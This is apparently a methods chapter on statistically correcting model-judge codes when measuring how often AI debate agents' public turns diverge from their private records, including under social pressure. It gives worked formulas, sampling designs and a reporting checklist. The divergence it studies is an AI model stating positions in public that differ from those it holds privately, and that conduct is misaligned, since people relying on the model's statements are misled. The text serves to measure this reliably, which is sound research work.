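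Surveys often check answers by asking the same question on separate occasions. In *Trump wants to investigate purported mass voter fraud*, Ansolabehere and colleagues point out that 85 people said they were non-citizens in both 2010 and 2012, and that none of them had voted. They conclude that the best estimate of the share of non-citizens who vote is zero. But zero cases out of 85 are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Richman, Earnest and Chattha, who had originally claimed that some non-citizens take part in elections, maintain in *Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking* (2016) that the claim holds under several ways of accounting for response error, including repeated questions.

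A debate study can strengthen the test by applying two different methods to both channels, such as a model judge and a forced-choice probe. If each method falsely finds divergence at 9.5% of points and their errors are independent, both will falsely find it at only 0.9% of points.

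## Correcting and reporting the estimates

If researchers know how often a judge misreads texts, they can estimate the true rate of divergence from the observed rate. The simplest correction takes one line of algebra, but it relies on assumptions that debates often violate. More reliable corrections need people to code a sample of pairs, each containing an agent's public turn and its private record at the same point in the debate.

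### Inverting the simple formula

Observed divergence D depends on the true rate d and on q, the probability that exactly one of the two codes is wrong. With two categories, solving the earlier formula for d gives

d = (D − q) / (1 − 2q)

If the judge misreads 5% of texts in each channel, q is 9.5%. An observed divergence of 25% then becomes

(0.25 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 19.1%

The estimate depends on how well the researchers know the error rate, especially when divergence is rare:

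| Errors in each channel | Estimate if 25% observed | Estimate if 10% observed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20.5% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 19.1% | 0.6% |
| 6% | 17.7% | −1.7% |

Researchers should report a negative estimate with its interval, even though a rate cannot be negative. Replacing such estimates with zero would make an average over several conditions too high.

Each condition also needs its own q. In the constructed example of social pressure, no agent diverged, but the judge's codes showed a divergence of 5.8% without pressure and 21.8% with it. Both figures fall to zero if researchers correct each condition with its own q. If they use the q from the condition without pressure for both, the estimate with pressure is 18.1%, and the false effect grows from 16 to 18 percentage points.

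### Correcting a single channel

Judges rarely misread both sides equally often. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from research on imperfect diagnostic tests, allows for two different error rates. Sensitivity is the share of texts truly "for" that the judge codes as "for", and specificity is the share of all other texts that it correctly codes as something else. If θ is the true share of "for", the judge's share is

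p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

and therefore

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. The formula for d applies the same correction to divergence, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 1 − q.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this estimator for model judges. In the paper's example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates true shares below 75% and understates those above it, so the raw codes pull the estimate for every condition towards 75%.

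They also provide an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. Without its small adjustments for sample size, the variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

where Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of turns that only the judge coded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-coded turns that are truly "for" and truly something else. The human-coded turns have to be separate from the other n, a condition that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly.

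Suppose the judge codes 45% of 1,000 public turns as "for", with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, each estimated from 100 human-coded turns. The corrected share is 47.1%, with a 95% interval of about ±5.6 points. The uncorrected 45% would have an interval of ±3.1 points. Having the judge code more turns helps only a little, because even with unlimited turns the interval would be ±4.2 points.

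Lee and colleagues show that error rates measured on one set of human-coded texts can be used for texts with a different mix of positions, as long as the judge's errors depend only on the true position. In debates, the errors probably also depend on the channel, since public and private texts differ in style. Error rates measured in one channel may therefore not apply to the other.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers by two models to exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. In one case, using the same error rates for both models made the corrected difference clearly negative although the true difference was positive. The mismatch causes larger errors when J is small, because the correction divides by J. In one of Fiedler's simulations,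 shared error rates eventually made the comparison worse than no correction at all.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each group and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the rates are equal, particularly with a small sample. In a debate study, the groups are the combinations of channel and condition.

Even perfectly corrected totals for both channels don't give the share of agents that diverge, because the totals don't show which public turn belongs with which private record. If 50% of the public turns and 50% of the private records support closure, every agent might hold the same position in both channels, or every agent might hold opposite ones. With true shares of 47% in public and 29% in private, divergence could be anywhere from 18% to 76%.

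### Having people code pairs

The solution is to have people code both texts in a sample of pairs. The coders still work blind, and the researchers match the texts up afterwards.

Suppose the judge marks 200 of 1,000 pairs as divergent. The researchers draw 100 of these at random, and another 100 from the remaining 800. People find 70 divergent pairs in the first sample and 4 in the second:

| Judge's result | Pairs | Pairs people coded | Truly divergent | Estimated total |
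|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent | 200 | 100 | 70 | 140 |
| Matching | 800 | 100 | 4 | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 74 | 172 |

The estimated divergence is 17.2%. Its standard error is

√(0.2² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.8² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 100) ≈ 0.018

which gives a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points, before any allowance for several pairs coming from the same debate. The judge's raw figure of 20% would have had a narrower interval, from 17.5% to 22.5%, that just misses the corrected estimate.

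About three quarters of the variance comes from pairs the judge coded as matching. Each divergent pair that people find there adds 0.8 points to the estimate, because it stands for eight pairs. Checking only the pairs coded as divergent would be easier, but the estimate would be 14.0% and would miss the other 32 divergent pairs.

Researchers who calculate error rates from this sample have to weight it, because it contains half of the pairs the judge marked as divergent but only an eighth of the others. People found 74 divergent pairs in the sample, and the judge had marked 70 of them. Weighting lowers the judge's sensitivity from 95% (70/74) to 81% (140/172) and raises its specificity from 76% to 93%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a divergence of 17.2% with the weighted rates and −5.4% with the unweighted ones.

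To compare two conditions, the researchers need a sample like this from each. If both intervals are ±3.6 points, the interval for the difference is about ±5 points. This is precise enough to detect a large effect of social pressure, but not a difference of 3 points.

All of these corrections move the estimate towards the reference codes, including any mistakes in them. For instance, Huang and colleagues used a second model judge as the reference when they adjusted their rate of false private answers from 60.5% to 57.8%. If human coders overlook the same conditions as the judge, the corrected figure will contain that error too.

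### Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning

Prediction-powered inference starts with the human codes and uses the judge's codes to reduce the effect of chance. Suppose people code 200 pairs drawn at random from all 1,000 and find that 15% diverge. The judge marks 17% of the same pairs as divergent, but 20% of the full set. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly too few divergent pairs, and the method raises the human figure:

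estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share overall − judge's share in the sample)

Fiedler uses a version called PPI++, which chooses λ to make the variance small. The estimate is 18% when λ is 1 and stays at 15% when λ is 0, because the judge then has no influence. For the judge in the table, the best λ is about 0.66, which is the difference between the rates people found in the two groups (70% and 4%). This gives an estimate of 17.0%.

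Design-based supervised learning applies a similar idea to regressions, so researchers can use it to test whether pressure, the choice of model or the turn number affects divergence. In its simplest form, it gives every pair a corrected value. A pair that nobody checked keeps the judge's code, 1 for divergent and 0 for matching. For a checked pair, the value is

judge's code + (human code − judge's code) / probability of being checked

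In the example, the researchers checked half of the pairs marked as divergent. A confirmed divergence keeps the value 1, and a false alarm gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.5 = −1. They checked an eighth of the other pairs, so a missed divergence gets 0 + 1/0.125 = 8. The marked pairs add up to 100 + 70 − 30 = 140, and the four missed divergences add 4 × 8 = 32, which gives the same total of 172 as before. The regression then uses these values as its outcome. They are right on average, although −1 and 8 make no sense as values for a single pair.

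*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) states that this method remains valid however biased the model's labels are. It requires only that each text's probability of being coded by a human is known and not too close to zero. Prediction-powered inference also assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy, but the human-coded pairs must be a random sample of the pairs under study. If they are, a poor judge widens the confidence interval but does not bias the estimate.

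The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use error rates from another set of texts, but only if those rates are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the human-coded texts come from a different population. A validation sample drawn only from debates without pressure therefore can't correct the codes from debates with pressure.

Random sampling is necessary because the judge's errors aren't spread evenly. If coders check the first debates in a file, or skip turns that take too long to understand, the sample will contain too few of the texts that the judge gets wrong. Checking only the texts on which the judge reports low confidence misses its confident mistakes. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, the choice between random sampling and methods that favour difficult texts made little difference on average. Researchers can code difficult texts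 more often, but the guarantee holds only if every text has some chance of selection and they use the right weights.

### When human codes alone do as well

Whether the judge's codes are worth using depends on how accurate the judge is. If researchers use only people's codes for 200 random pairs, an estimate of 17.2% has an interval of about ±5.2 points. Adding the judge's codes narrowed the interval to ±3.6 points in the example. Without the judge, people would have to code about 430 pairs to get an interval that narrow.

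Suppose the judge again marks 200 of 1,000 pairs, but people confirm only 30 of 100 marked pairs and find 14 divergent pairs among 100 unmarked ones. The estimate is still 17.2% (60 + 112 = 172 pairs), but the interval is ±5.7 points. Coding 200 random pairs without a judge would have given a slightly narrower interval. J is only 0.18, so the judge's codes contain very little information about which pairs diverge.

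Baumann and colleagues collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets, including stance detection, and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

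GPT-4o, the best model on this measure, produced a significant difference for 26.3% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Of the hypotheses where the human labels did show a difference, it missed 31.7% and reversed the direction of 4.3%. The study averages the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis to get an overall risk of 31%. For the smallest models the risk was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels.

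Accuracy did not reliably predict this risk. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement between human annotators did not correlate significantly with the risk, so a high kappa between coders doesn't show that a judge is safe to use.

The researchers then compared 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Replacing some model labels with human ones and making no other correction left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model labels brought it to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong and then adjusts for this, reached the intended 5% with the same number of human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives. But the corrections raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage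 points compared with the uncorrected mix of human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the best result on average, an overall risk of about 20%.

The comparison favours human labels in two ways. The researchers treated those labels as free of error and removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Some samples also covered much of the data they had to match. In the climate stance task, for example, 1,000 labels cover more than half of the 1,793 texts. The best models in the study are also old now. A current judge on a clear codebook may therefore be more useful than these results suggest, but researchers should always also calculate the estimate from the human codes alone. That simpler estimate is preferable if its interval is about as narrow as the corrected estimate's.

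### Better codes and bounded errors

Improving the codes can help more than a better formula. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) proposes a workflow called SILICON. Annotators revise the codebook together until they agree, label a reference sample with it, and only then compare prompts and models. The reference samples typically contain 100 to 200 documents.

In a simulation, Cheng and colleagues examined how errors in the labels affect a regression with a true effect of 1. Ten simulated models labelled the data, and the one that agreed best with the human reference supplied the labels for the regression. These are the averages over 1,000 repetitions:

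| | Conventional practice | SILICON |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the human reference | 15% | 2% |
| Accuracy of the simulated models | 65–85% | 75–95% |
| Estimated effect | 0.696 | 0.925 |
| 95% intervals that contain the true effect | 31.7% | 89.6% |
| Best model chosen | 79.7% | 98.1% |

The values in the first two rows are assumed, so the simulation shows the benefit of cleaner labels but not that the workflow produces them. Even in the better case, the intervals contain the true effect less often than they should. The simulation also uses labels as the explanatory variable and spreads errors evenly over the categories, which shrinks the estimated effect. In a study of divergence, the labels are usually the outcome, and uneven errors can exaggerate an effect or create a false one.

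In tests on six real tasks, refined guidelines raised a model's kappa with human coders by 0.1 to 0.5. But the human codes followed the refined guidelines in every comparison, which put a model using the earlier guidelines at a disadvantage. The increase shows that the model could follow the new rules, but it is weaker evidence that the new codes are more valid.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that tries to get more out of a small human-coded sample. It uses maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed codes most probable, to estimate the true rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. The last two can vary only within ranges calculated from the human-coded texts. For example, if a judge wrongly marked 12 of 166 matching pairs as divergent, its estimated false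 positive rate would have to lie between about 5% and 10%. These ranges prevent implausible estimates of the judge's error rates when there are few human labels.

On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version that splits the texts by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, these reductions are equivalent to adding roughly 10% and 43% more labels. Only the second would save a debate study much work.

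The ranges are 75% intervals, so each will often exclude the true value, which biases the estimate. In a simplified analysis with fixed error rates, Shen and colleagues show that adding data does not remove this bias. The false positive rate matters most when divergence is rare. If 3% of pairs truly diverge, a small error in the false positive rate shifts the estimate about 32 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. The method currently handles only two categories, so it can estimate the share of divergent pairs but not a full table of positions.

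### Resampling debates and questions

The intervals so far ignore that several pairs can come from the same debate. Suppose the 200 human-coded pairs come from 40 debates with five pairs each, and the correlation within a debate is 0.5. The variance is then larger by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

and the interval of ±3.6 points becomes about ±6.2. Spreading the 200 pairs over 200 debates avoids most of this loss for the same amount of human coding.

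Researchers can account for both the clustering and the correction by resampling whole debates, as for agreement between coders. Each debate keeps all its codes and sampling weights. The researchers recalculate the judge's error rates and the corrected divergence for every new sample, because otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the error rates. If the error rates come from a separate set of human-coded texts, the researchers should resample that set separately, as Fiedler does. When the same debate runs under two conditions, both versions should stay together in each new sample.

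Researchers who want to generalise beyond the questions they used should resample whole questions, which requires a reasonable number of them. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues used three decisions, too few to show how much divergence would vary across others. Repeating the same three more times would make the estimates for those decisions more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the results hold for other decisions, such as a dispute about a high street.

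### Different rules for hedges

Corrected estimates also depend on the rule for hedges. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors between neighbouring categories on an ordered scale (for positions, confusing "hedged" with "for") from errors that skip at least one category (confusing "against" with "for"). A single accuracy figure combines the two, although only the second kind can put an agent on the wrong side.

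Researchers can apply several definitions of divergence to the same human codes. Suppose 25 of the 70 confirmed pairs in the example have "for" in one channel and "against" in the other, while the other 45 and the 4 missed pairs have a hedge in one channel. Divergence is 17.2% if hedges count and 5.0% if only opposite sides do. Both figures are correct, and readers need both to see that most of the divergence involves hedging.

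Under the stricter rule, people found no opposite positions among the 100 pairs that the judge had coded as matching, so the usual interval formula treats that group's rate as if it were known to be zero. But 0 of 100 is compatible with a rate as high as 3.6%, which would raise the overall estimate of 5.0% by as much as 2.9 points. An exact interval for that group accounts for this uncertainty.

Researchers should also repeat the analysis with and without "no position". If pressure raises divergence in both analyses, the finding doesn't depend on whether that category is included. If divergence rises only when "no position" is included, researchers should conclude that pressure made agents hedge more in one channel than in the other.

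### Fixing the codebook and judge in advance

Trying several judges and then choosing the one with the most interesting result can produce almost any finding. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt tested by Baumann and colleagues did show one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. Part of the reason is the number of attempts, since seven models with five prompts each give 35 chances of a false positive. Readers can't tell that this has happened if a paper reports only one of those attempts.

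Researchers should choose the codebook, judge, prompt, correction method and main rule for coding hedges before they see any results by condition. They can develop the prompt on one set of human-coded texts, but they need a fresh set to estimate the error rates without overstating the prompt's accuracy. If they have to change the codebook later, they should report the results under both versions.

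If the provider replaces the judge during the study, the researchers have to recode the texts and estimate the error rates again. Cheng and colleagues recommend finding an open model as a backup. For every task on which a closed model did best, they found an open one whose accuracy wasn't detectably different. With samples of a few hundred documents, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the backup needs its own validation.

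### A reporting checklist

A study that compares public and private positions should report:

- The debated questions as full sentences, the codebook, and any changes to it after coding began.
- The exact public and private prompts, what each agent could see, and when each answer took place.
- The judge's model version, prompt and settings, and every other judge or prompt that the researchers tried.
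- What the judge and the human coders knew about the channel, condition and role.
- The number of questions, debates and pairs, with missing and unreadable outputs for each channel and condition.
- How the researchers drew the validation sample, including the probability of selection for each group of texts.
- Agreement between the human coders before discussion, by category and channel.
- The judge's confusion matrix for each channel and condition, with the number of texts behind every rate.
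- The full table of public codes against private codes, including hedges and turns without a position.
- The re-asking baseline and the divergence in a control condition.
- Divergence before and after correction, and the estimate from the human codes alone.
- The interval for each estimate, and whether the researchers resampled pairs, debates or questions.
- The results under each rule for hedges, with the rule they chose in advance marked as the main one.
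- The texts, all original codes and the analysis program, so that others can apply a different rule or correction.
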